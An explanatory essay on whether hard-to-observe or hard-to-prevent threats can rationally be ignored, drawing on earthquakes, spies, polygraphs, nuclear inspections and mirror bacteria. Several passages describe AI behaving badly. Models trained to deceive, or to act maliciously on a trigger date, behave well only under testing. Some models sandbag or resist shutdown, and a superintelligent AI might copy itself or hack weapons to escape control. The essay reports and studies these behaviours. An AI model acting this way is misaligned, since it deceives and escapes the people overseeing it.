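# Is It Rational to Ignore Threats That Are Hard to Observe or Prevent?

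## The question, and what "hard to observe" and "hard to prevent" mean

Security services, health authorities and AI regulators all have to plan for threats that they will probably miss until it is too late, and for threats that they could not stop even with a warning. People disagree about how much attention such threats deserve. Some say none, because attention takes time and money, which are wasted if it can't change anything. Others want to make the threats visible, and to ban anything whose owner refuses to let it be inspected. A third group would put the effort into protections that work whether or not anyone sees the threat coming.

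A spy in a government agency has passed vetting, has a badge and a password, and on most days does the same work as his colleagues. Security specialists call him an insider, meaning a person or system that misuses access an organisation gave it on trust. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, treat the spy as the model case of the covert insider and add that the best ones may never be discovered. Organisations then underestimate the problem because they take a lack of evidence as a sign that nothing is happening.

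A virus can be hard to observe even when no one is hiding it. If people spread it for two days before they feel ill, temperature checks at an airport will miss most of the carriers who travel during those two days.

Or suppose a government has agreed to declare its large data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where developers train AI models, but leaves one off the list. From the road, the undeclared centre looks like a warehouse with a lot of cooling equipment.

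The last case is an AI model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Researchers have built small versions of this in experiments that Martin and Mercer cite. They trained language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to act maliciously in secret or to change their behaviour on a certain date, and later safety training did not fully remove the deception.

### Seeing, stopping and limiting the damage

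All four cases are hard to observe. Whether anyone could prevent them and how much harm they would do are separate questions, but people tend to confuse the three when they ask whether to ignore such threats.

A threat is hard to observe when the available methods are likely to miss it before it does harm. It is hard to prevent when nobody can make it much less likely to happen, though people may still be able to reduce the damage. A threat can have either property without the other. Forecasters can track a hurricane for days, but nobody can stop it. Nobody can see, smell or taste the toxin that causes botulism in tinned food, yet canneries prevent it very reliably by heating every tin enough to kill the bacteria, without knowing which tins are contaminated.

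It is possible to limit the damage from a threat without observing or preventing it. An agency that gives each officer only the files his job requires limits what a spy among them can take. Clean indoor air lowers the number of people a carrier infects. An operator can keep an AI model away from systems where a lapse would be disastrous. It is much less clear what limiting the damage from the undeclared data centre would involve, since the damage depends on what somebody later does with the model trained there.

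Earthquakes are a clear example of a threat that people can neither foresee to the day nor prevent. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It defines a prediction as one that gives the date and time, the place and the magnitude. Its scientists can calculate the probability that a significant earthquake will strike a given area within a certain number of years. The agency describes one apparent success in China several decades ago, when small tremors and odd animal behaviour led many people to sleep outdoors before a destructive earthquake. There were no such signs before the next large earthquake in China, and thousands died. The USGS therefore focuses on long-term work such as making structures safer.

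That work helps. After a very strong earthquake hit Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, the Architectural Institute of Japan surveyed every building in selected districts of three badly damaged municipalities, and a government committee sorted the wooden ones by age. Japan had tightened its building code in 1981, requiring more wall to resist shaking, and again in 2000, when it specified how builders must fasten the joints. *令和6年能登半島地震における建築物構造被害の原因分析を行う委員会 最終とりまとめ* (2025), the committee's final report from Japan's land and infrastructure ministry (MLIT), gives the collapse rates. Of the wooden buildings from before the 1981 code, 19.4% collapsed, compared with 5.4% of those from between 1981 and 2000 and 0.7% (4 of 608) of those from 2000 onwards. At the oldest group's rate, about 118 of those 608 would have collapsed.

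The survey counts buildings, but Yamazaki reports in *Damage to Wooden Houses Caused by the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* that collapsing houses also caused most of the more than 240 deaths.

Some of the gap between old and new buildings may be due to rot rather than the code, since older timber houses have had longer to decay. Retrofits offer a partial check, because they strengthen an old frame. NILIM's *令和６年能登半島地震建築物被害調査等報告*, a follow-up from the ministry's research institute, found 38 older wooden buildings in the survey area whose owners had strengthened them with public subsidies. None collapsed, whereas about seven would have at the rate for older buildings. The sample is small, and owners who pay for a retrofit probably look after their houses in other ways too. But the result agrees with the main survey, as does the evidence from the four newer buildings that collapsed. As far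 as the MLIT committee could establish, three of them fell short of the code because they had too little wall or badly balanced walls.

The carpenter who fitted stronger joints in 2003 did not need to know that an earthquake would strike on New Year's Day 2024. Even the building code somewhat underestimated the local danger. It let engineers in northern Noto design for 90% of the standard earthquake force, and instruments in Wajima and Suzu recorded shaking above the code's design level.

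Earthquakes are in one respect an easier threat than attackers, who study defences and look for weak points. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an arms race in which intelligent opponents change their behaviour in response to what the defender does. The Noto figures show that a protection can work with no warning at all, but they don't show how well one would hold up against somebody trying to get round it.

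### The argument for ignoring, step by step

The case for paying no attention to a threat of this kind can take the form of a short argument:

1. A threat merits attention only if attention can improve what we do.
2. If we cannot observe the threat, we cannot tell when, where or against whom to act.
3. Without that knowledge, no action helps.
4. So ignoring the threat is rational.

Step 1 is common ground. People who want inspections and people who want stronger buildings also think that attention has to earn its keep.

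Those who want to make threats visible reject step 2. They argue that "cannot observe" usually describes current methods, which improve when someone funds them. They add that inspectors can see when an owner refuses them entry, so a rule against uninspected facilities lets the authorities act against that owner even when they know nothing of what goes on inside. This works best for buildings the authorities already know about, because they would first have to find an undeclared data centre.

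Some protections, such as locks, backups and building codes, work without anyone detecting the threat. The general name for them is detection-independent measures. People who favour them can accept all of step 2, but they reject step 3. The Noto survey shows that step 3 does not always hold.

Step 2 also implies that a planner must know when, where and against whom a threat will occur, which is more than most actions require. The USGS doesn't know when the next large earthquake will happen, but its hazard maps show roughly where to expect strong shaking, which is enough for a building code. An agency may not know which of its officers is a spy but still know which files a spy would want. Anyone who can describe a threat well enough to propose ignoring it already knows something about it, and the practical question is whether they know enough to choose an action.

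A careful defender of ignoring these threats can reply well to all this by weakening step 3. Perhaps some action would help, but without knowing when, where or against whom, no action would help enough to be worth taking. I think most people who find the argument persuasive have this version in mind.

 It is much harder to dismiss than the original. It is also a claim about quantities, so somebody has to estimate them.

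### Expected loss, base rates and false alarms

The standard way to estimate them starts from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000. The space shuttle shows how much expected loss depends on the probability estimate. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put it at about 1 in 100 launches. With seven people aboard, the expected loss is 0.00007 lives per launch using the managers' figure and 0.07 using the engineers' figure, a thousand times as much.

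The philosopher Price concludes from this way of thinking that the worse the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A low probability alone is therefore not enough to justify ignoring a threat.

Expected loss can be estimated without foreseeing the particular event. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that the earthquake requirements added to American codes since about 1990 save $7 billion in the long term for each year's new buildings, at an extra construction cost of $600 million. The largest share of the saving, $3 billion, comes from avoided property losses, and about $1 billion comes from avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The estimate is based on how often earthquakes of various sizes strike each place and doesn't require predicting when they will strike. Any protection should be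 judged by the same comparison, which is whether it removes more expected loss than it costs.

A base rate is how common a threat is in the population being searched. A false alarm is a harmless case that the test flags as a threat. When the base rate is low, false alarms can far outnumber real detections, even with a good test. If an agency has 100,000 staff, 10 of them spies, and its screening test catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9 spies and about 1,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will be spies. The tenth spy passes, which is why a clean result is weak reassurance when a test often misses. Supposed warning signs of earthquakes have the same problem with false alarms. The USGS points out that swarms of small tremors are common and that a large earthquake rarely follows.

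How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two institutions that make opposite choices. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Searching for hidden threats can resemble either case. A search that would be sensible if the people it flagged were interviewed again may be indefensible if they were fired.

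### Ignoring a threat and deciding to spend nothing on it

Someone who ignores a threat never asks how likely it is or what it would do. A person who works through those questions once may also spend nothing, after deciding that no available measure is worth its price, so an outsider could not tell the two apart from their budgets alone.

Choosing to spend nothing extra on a threat after weighing the costs and benefits is different from ignoring it. For example, the National Institute of Building Sciences calculated, for each American county, whether making new buildings stronger against earthquakes than the 2015 model code required would be worth the cost. It would be in about 400 counties. In roughly 2,700, the best amount of extra strength was none.

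The difference shows when circumstances change, because a considered decision leaves an estimate that someone can check. Japan made such a decision when it allowed weaker design in supposedly quieter regions, based on past earthquakes. Strong shaking has since struck such regions repeatedly. The MLIT committee found no collapse in Noto that it could attribute to the allowance, but it has called for a review.

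If its premises hold, the four-step argument supports spending nothing on a threat. It doesn't support skipping the estimate, because only an estimate can show that the weaker version of step 3 is true of a particular threat. The estimate may be quick, and a few minutes may be enough for a far-fetched threat. Someone who defends ignoring these threats can accept this and still hold that, for most threats nobody can see or stop, the right amount to spend will turn out to be zero.

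## The case for ignoring such threats

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard described a way to calculate the value of information. You compare the best choice you could make without the information to the choices you would make after learning it. If every possible answer would lead you to the same choice, the information has no value. People who favor ignoring hidden threats can use this reasoning, because a test that often misses a threat and often raises false alarms may never give a result that would change your choice.

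### What a test is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hacker is hiding in a company's network and will soon do $10 million of damage. The company could remove the hacker in time by rebuilding the network for $500,000. The expected loss from doing nothing is only $100,000, which is less than the cost of rebuilding, so the company should do nothing.

A salesman now offers a scan that finds 30% of hidden hackers and wrongly flags 10% of clean networks. Of 1,000 companies in this position, 10 have a hacker. The scan flags 3 of those and 99 of the clean ones, so a flagged company has a 3 in 102 chance of having a hacker and an expected loss of $294,000, which is still less than the cost of rebuilding. The company shouldn't rebuild even if it is flagged, so it shouldn't pay anything for the scan.

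A perfect scan would be worth up to $95,000, because the company would rebuild only in the 1% of cases where it had to, at an average cost of $5,000. People who want to make threats visible would therefore tell the company to look for a better scan, which is good advice if somebody can build one.

But if the company could prevent the same damage for $50,000 by moving its valuable files to a machine with no network connection, it should do so without scanning first. It should still move them if a scan found nothing.

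| Scan result | Chance of a hacker | Expected loss from doing nothing | Best choice if protection costs $500,000 | Best choice if protection costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 1% | $100,000 | Do nothing | Protect |
| Flagged | 2.9% | $294,000 | Do nothing | Protect |
| Not flagged | 0.8% | $78,000 | Do nothing | Protect |

The scan is worthless at either price. At the lower price, this is because protecting is the best choice whatever the scan shows. So it can be worth acting against a threat even when nobody can learn anything useful about it.

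### Scarce attention

Even useful information takes time to gather. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs introduced the term "rational ignorance" for cases where learning about something takes more effort than the knowledge is worth. His best-known example is the voter, who gains little by studying the candidates because one vote almost never decides an election. The economist Christopher Sims later developed a theory of "rational inattention", in which people can take in only so much information and must choose what to focus on. An official with one analyst and twenty threats faces the same choice. If the analyst can do a lot about floods and nothing about undetectable spies, she should work on floods.

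The argument for ignoring such threats is hard to fault as advice about priorities, but it only partly applies to governments. Downs's voter can reasonably stay ignorant because the result hardly depends on her. But if a health ministry decides not to study a disease, there may be nobody else to do it. Some protections, such as building codes, also need little further attention once they are in place.

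A policy of ignoring whatever is hard to check also gives opponents a reason to make checking harder. Sellers of poor products already do this by adding options and features until a proper comparison is no longer worth the shopper's trouble. A state with an undeclared data centre could likewise make it harder for inspectors to check.

### Probabilities too small to count

Another defence of ignoring some threats is that they are too unlikely to matter. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He wants to avoid the absurd choices that maximizing expected value can require. In a case called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the sum until the expected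 gain exceeds the value of your wallet. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. But half of all games pay only $2, so a person willing to pay any price to play would almost certainly end up poor.

Proposed thresholds for ignoring a small probability vary widely. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an essay on this debate, Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000 and the mathematician Condorcet at 1 in 144,768. Almost everything that governments worry about is more likely than Monton's threshold. Buffon's would let a government ignore a pollutant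 that gave each American a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying, even though the pollutant would kill about 17,000 people.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) pose a dilemma for the principle of ignoring "de minimis" risks, those too small to bother with. If each town judges a new chemical by the risk to its own residents, every town may call the risk negligible even though somebody in the country is almost sure to die. If a regulator judges it by the risk to the whole population over time, he has to predict which other chemicals people will introduce later, and the principle no longer saves any effort.

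They also describe two playground paints that are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. Anyone who counts that chance as zero has no reason to choose the safer paint, even if it costs no more. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that the risk researchers Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice. It does help regulators decide what to study, since they can't study every tiny risk, but that is a weak reason to turn down a precaution that costs nothing extra.

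The probability of a threat also depends on how narrowly people describe it. The chance that a major earthquake would hit Noto at ten past four on New Year's Day 2024 was tiny, but the chance that one would hit some part of Japan within a few decades was high. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises a general form of this problem for views like Monton's. Some lotteries have only low-probability outcomes, and it would be a mistake to ignore any of them. Defenders of such views need a way to tell these lotteries from the mugger's offer.

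Another reason to treat tiny probabilities as zero, given in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that the evidence is often too coarse to show how small they are. Evidence about hidden threats is scarce, which may seem to make this reason fit them well, but it also means the true probability may be much larger than anyone thinks.

*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) disputes the belief that scientists will find any serious risk if they look for it. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation-safety specialists, came close to that belief. It advised against numerical risk estimates for people who had received less than 5 rem of radiation in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime, on the grounds that nobody could detect harm at such doses.

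Hansson asks us to imagine two substances, each of which gives cancer to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105 per 1,000 people, and researchers can't tell the extra five from random variation, even though the substance is just as dangerous as the first.

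He then compares the risks that studies can detect with those that regulators accept. As a rule of thumb, a study of human populations can reliably detect an increase of about 10% or more in the rate of a disease. If a tenth of people die of the disease anyway, a substance that kills one in a hundred people exposed may escape notice. Regulators commonly draw the line at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A study could therefore miss a substance a thousand times deadlier than they would normally accept.

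Monton's threshold stays the same however bad the outcome would be, but under Price's principle the threshold falls as the possible damage grows. Price infers that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe need much stronger evidence than people who want to take it seriously. He offers the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

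Taken alone, Price's principle would have us give in to Pascal's mugger, who can always threaten a bigger disaster. The principle should apply only when there is some evidence for the threat. The mugger offers none beyond his word, whereas the engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had data on its seals.

### The cost of chasing false alarms

Attending to some threats costs too much. Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue this in *Chasing Ghosts* about the American search for terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Within weeks of the attacks, the director of the FBI told President Bush that there were 331 potential al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Intelligence sources soon gave reporters figures of 2,000 to 5,000, but investigators found hardly any.

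Mueller and Stewart estimate that the U.S. government had followed up well over 10 million leads since 2001 and that, even on generous assumptions, only one in 10,000 pointed to anything real. They count 62 cases of Islamist plots against the United States, involving about 100 people.

In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Talk*, Mueller explains that the FBI used to sort its leads and drop the weakest, but after the attacks its director ordered agents to follow up every one. One lead was an email from the Philippines that threatened to attack America unless it paid $999,999,999, and ended with a written-out evil laugh. The FBI had the Philippine authorities visit the sender's parents.

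Mueller estimates that the FBI's counterterrorism work costs $3 billion a year. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so counting lives alone, the work would have to prevent 300 deaths a year to justify its cost, or about one attack on the scale of 11 September every ten years. Counting damage to property and the economy would lower that number. Stewart, an engineer who also studies floods and cyclones, calculates that over forty years, including 2001, an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist was about 1 in 4 million a year, or about 80 deaths a year. He says society tends to accept a risk of up to 1 in a million from other dangers.

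Police were hunting terrorists throughout the forty years in this comparison, so the low figure doesn't show how many people would die if the FBI stopped looking. Stewart himself says the figure is probably low partly because policing works and partly because few people plan attacks. It also depends heavily on a single day in 2001, so it is a poor guide to attacks that are even rarer and deadlier.

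Mueller and Stewart want governments to hold counterterrorism to the same tests as other safety spending, not to ignore terrorism. Mueller's example is the rear seat belt, which the American government required in new cars but not in old ones because adding it to old cars cost too much. Their argument counts against following up every lead, but the FBI could meet much of it by going back to sorting leads.

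### Claims that nobody can test

Critics of warnings about AI sometimes object that no evidence could show the warnings to be wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with methods like today's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in opposing the book, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI and would suffer if governments halted AI development as the book urges.

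Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about what AI models want should predict something about the models people can already examine. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what a model wants, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot. They add that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

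The cookie example works because very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable base rate for AI systems more capable than people. A model may also have been trained to look well behaved, whereas nobody has trained the colleague to look generous. The model's good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than the colleague's, though it is still evidence.

Being unable to test for a danger doesn't show that it is absent. If a model that hides bad goals perfectly would behave just like a model that has none, then good behavior can't confirm that a model is safe. The critics have a stronger case against confident predictions of doom, because the claim that extinction is nearly certain requires a lot of evidence, much more than the claim that a model might be hiding something and is worth checking.

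Other critics think researchers can test such claims but have done it badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In the ape research, a chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which thrilled many scientists. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

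Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI work, such as relying on striking anecdotes and omitting control conditions. In a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. It did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Other researchers have told a model both to finish a task and to shut down, and treated its wavering as resistance to being switched off. The critics suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. If a model also wavers when someone tells it to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, its wavering about shutting down is not a sign that it wants to survive.

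These critics are in effect advising on how to test for scheming, so their criticisms can't support the claim that nobody can test for it. They say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that laboratory experiments have limits of this kind and proposes monitoring real incidents as well, but it still treats the behaviour seen so far as a concern.

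### Waiting for a warning

People may also leave a threat alone because they expect to have time to deal with it later. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct an argument of this kind from popular writing about superintelligent AI:

1. Before such an AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.
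2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to step in.
3. So people can prevent the disaster.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. But by 2023 he was warning that AI could threaten human existence, mainly through misuse.

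Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligent AI could hack into weapons systems or copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. New AI models have shown abilities that even their developers did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

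People may not recognise a threat in time if it is hard to observe. Inspectors can't intervene at any checkpoint in a data centre they don't know exists. The case for fixing AI models as problems appear has the same gap, since developers can only fix the problems they notice. If safety depends on somebody noticing a problem, that is a reason to pay people to look for it.

Even a clear warning may not prevent a disaster. Price retells the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he wrote to his managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials objected angrily,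 the managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle took off the next morning and exploded, killing all seven people on board.

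## The case for making threats visible, or forbidding what cannot be inspected

Roger Boisjoly's managers knew about the danger to *Challenger* because he had told them. When a threat is hidden, nobody even knows about it. Some people therefore want governments to spend more on better detectors. Others agree that being hidden makes a threat dangerous, but they expect some searches to fail, so they want any activity that inspectors can't check to stop until they can check it.

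### How weak detectors deter

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people considering a crime weigh the gain against an expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the punishment. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of $100,000. That should deter a fraudster who hopes to make $80,000, even though he would get away with it nine times out of ten.

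Deterrence changes the calculation for the company that had a 1% chance of a hidden hacker and no reason to buy a weak scan, because that calculation treated the 1% as fixed. If hackers avoid companies that scan, and the chance drops to 0.5%, the scan saves $50,000 in expected losses even if it finds no one. The company would have to act on some of the alarms, because hackers won't fear a scan if its results are always ignored. Some hackers would attack a different company instead, which is called displacement.

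According to Becker's formula, a government can deter crime as well by raising fines as by hiring detectives. But harsher penalties are little help against spies, who may already face life in prison. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught, which may be far from the real chance. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the American government, found no evidence that people confess more readily to a working polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The Council thought that any test could deter people who expected to be caught and to face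 serious consequences, but that evidence against the test would weaken its deterrent effect in the long run. It also expected surprise tests to work better than scheduled ones, but was struck by how little research there was on what makes such testing deter.

### Combining weak detectors

Several weak detectors together can guide a decision that one alone can't. Suppose the company runs five scans like the one the salesman offered, and that the scans make mistakes independently. Rebuilding for $500,000 to prevent $10 million of damage pays when the chance of a hacker is above 5%.

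| When the company raises the alarm | Hackers found | Clean networks flagged | Chance that a flagged company has a hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only scan flags it | 30% | 10% | 2.9% |
| At least one of five scans flags it | 83% | 41% | 2.0% |
| At least two of five flag it | 47% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| At least three of five flag it | 16% | 0.9% | 16% |

Rebuilding after any single flag would catch most of the hackers, but so many clean networks would also be flagged that rebuilding wouldn't pay. Waiting for three flags pays best, although it misses 84% of the hackers. Of 1,000 companies, about 10 would then rebuild, at a total cost of $5 million, and they would prevent about $16 million of damage. Five scans that are each worthless alone are therefore together worth about $11,000 to each company.

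The gain from running five scans depends entirely on their independence. If they all look for the same traces, a hacker who wipes those traces evades all five. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests uses different kinds of detectors, which pick up tremors in the ground, sound in the air and the sea, and radioactive particles in the air. An earthquake can shake the ground as a bomb does, but it doesn't release fresh fission products.

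### Nuclear safeguards

People who want to make threats visible often point to nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without the bomb promise not to acquire it and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors fit seals and cameras, check operating records and visit regularly, and some governments pass on what their satellites and spies find. The agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though inspection is only part of the reason, since many governments never wanted them.

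Someone who can't see a threat directly may still be able to see something it requires. Nuclear inspectors, for example, concentrate on producing the material for a weapon, the step that is hardest to hide. A state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but it usually needs large plants to make the enriched uranium or plutonium, and some of those plants give off detectable emissions.

Even so, the inspectors largely missed a big secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991. They had been checking the sites that Iraq declared, while much of the work went on elsewhere. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider inspection powers in states that consent. According to Allison and Herzog, other improvements in detection also tended to come in jumps after a crisis.

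The risk of detection also changes what states do. A government that fears exposure may "hedge" by building up its nuclear skills legally, under inspection, and putting off the decision to make a weapon. The inspectors have then deterred a secret programme, but the state is closer to a bomb than it was.

Allison and Herzog worry that technologies such as AI and 3D printing will help states improve concealment faster than inspectors can improve detection. In their simple simulation of this race, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. States begin secret programmes at a rate of one every twenty years. Inspectors find nearly all of them when detection is well ahead, but only 10% when concealment is well ahead. A crash investment programme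 would instead raise detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and would also improve the detectors.

In a second version, states start secret programmes up to four times as often once they see that hiding has become easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Concealment at first doubles about every | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, states seize the chance | Crash programme, states seize the chance |
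|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of the figures in the first two columns follow from one calculation. In a year when concealment is well ahead of detection, states start an average of 0.05 programmes and 90% escape detection, adding 0.045 undetected programmes. In the slowest case, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. That leaves 3.7 years at that rate, or 0.17 undetected programmes, which gives a 16% chance of at least one. In the fastest case, concealment overtakes detection after 13 months. The crash programme achieves almost nothing because it delays that by only about four months.

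Allison and Herzog offer the simulation as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and several of its inputs are guesses. They took the seven-month doubling time from the pace at which some AI abilities have improved. Hiding a plant may not get easier at that pace, because the plant still needs uranium, equipment and somewhere to put them. On the other hand, their slowest case assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and AI has already passed that level. They base their figure for how often states start secret programmes on four cases discovered since 1991, but two of those began earlier, and the count leaves out any programme that was never discovered.

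They favour early spending on detectors at the two slower speeds of the race. At the fastest speed, they expect more from controls on the technology itself and from giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Finding a spy with a polygraph is much harder than finding a reactor with a satellite. The National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than real polygraphs. The examiner scores each recording, and the agency decides which scores fail. It can set a strict threshold that catches most of the spies or a lenient one that spares most of the innocent.

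| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of those who pass who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the strict threshold, the agency must investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. A government commission said this had "a devastating effect on morale".

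The lenient threshold leaves only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs and now have a clean test on file. Passing the test only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 0.1% to 0.08%. Because so few people failed, the Council inferred that several agencies were using lenient thresholds. It also found that many officials thought a pass cleared an employee of suspicion. It judged that even if Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for about 15 years, had taken three such tests in that time, he would probably have done considerable damage before any of them caught him.

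A test of the same quality does far better on criminal suspects because a larger share of them are guilty. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. An agency could therefore improve its results by first using other evidence to narrow the field. The Council suggested investigating this approach, but it knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph for checking the people who failed, so they would need a full investigation.

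It also didn't expect much from spending more on the polygraph. Lying has no bodily sign of its own, and an honest employee who fears a false accusation may react just as a liar does. Some spies can also learn to control their reactions. A reactor, by contrast, gives off heat that most innocent buildings don't. More spending is therefore likely to make a hidden threat visible only if the threat leaves a distinctive trace.

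### Stopping what inspectors cannot check

If a search for a threat is likely to fail, a government could forbid the activity that causes it. The general argument for doing so is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is easy to accept. It rules out ignoring a chemical just because nobody has yet detected any harm from it, but it leaves open how much a government should do.

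The strong precautionary principle forbids any activity that might do serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe. A ban on whatever inspectors can't check is less demanding, because the owner only has to let inspectors in and give them something they can test. But if no test could tell a safe activity from a dangerous one, both rules would forbid the activity. Some campaigners want such a ban on superintelligent AI.

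### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

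In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against trying to create mirror bacteria. Antibodies and many other defences work by fitting the shape of a germ's molecules, so they might not fit those of a mirror germ. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that crops, livestock and wild animals could be just as vulnerable, that antibiotics might not work, and that the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria. Scientists who search sewage for pathogens would probably miss mirror bacteria, because the enzymes in standard genetic tests copy only ordinary DNA.

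The case for stopping first is strongest for mirror bacteria. Somebody would have to make one to find out for certain how it behaves, and if it escaped and spread, it might be impossible to get rid of. So the scientists asked for the strong form of precaution, in which nobody makes mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extremely dangerous.

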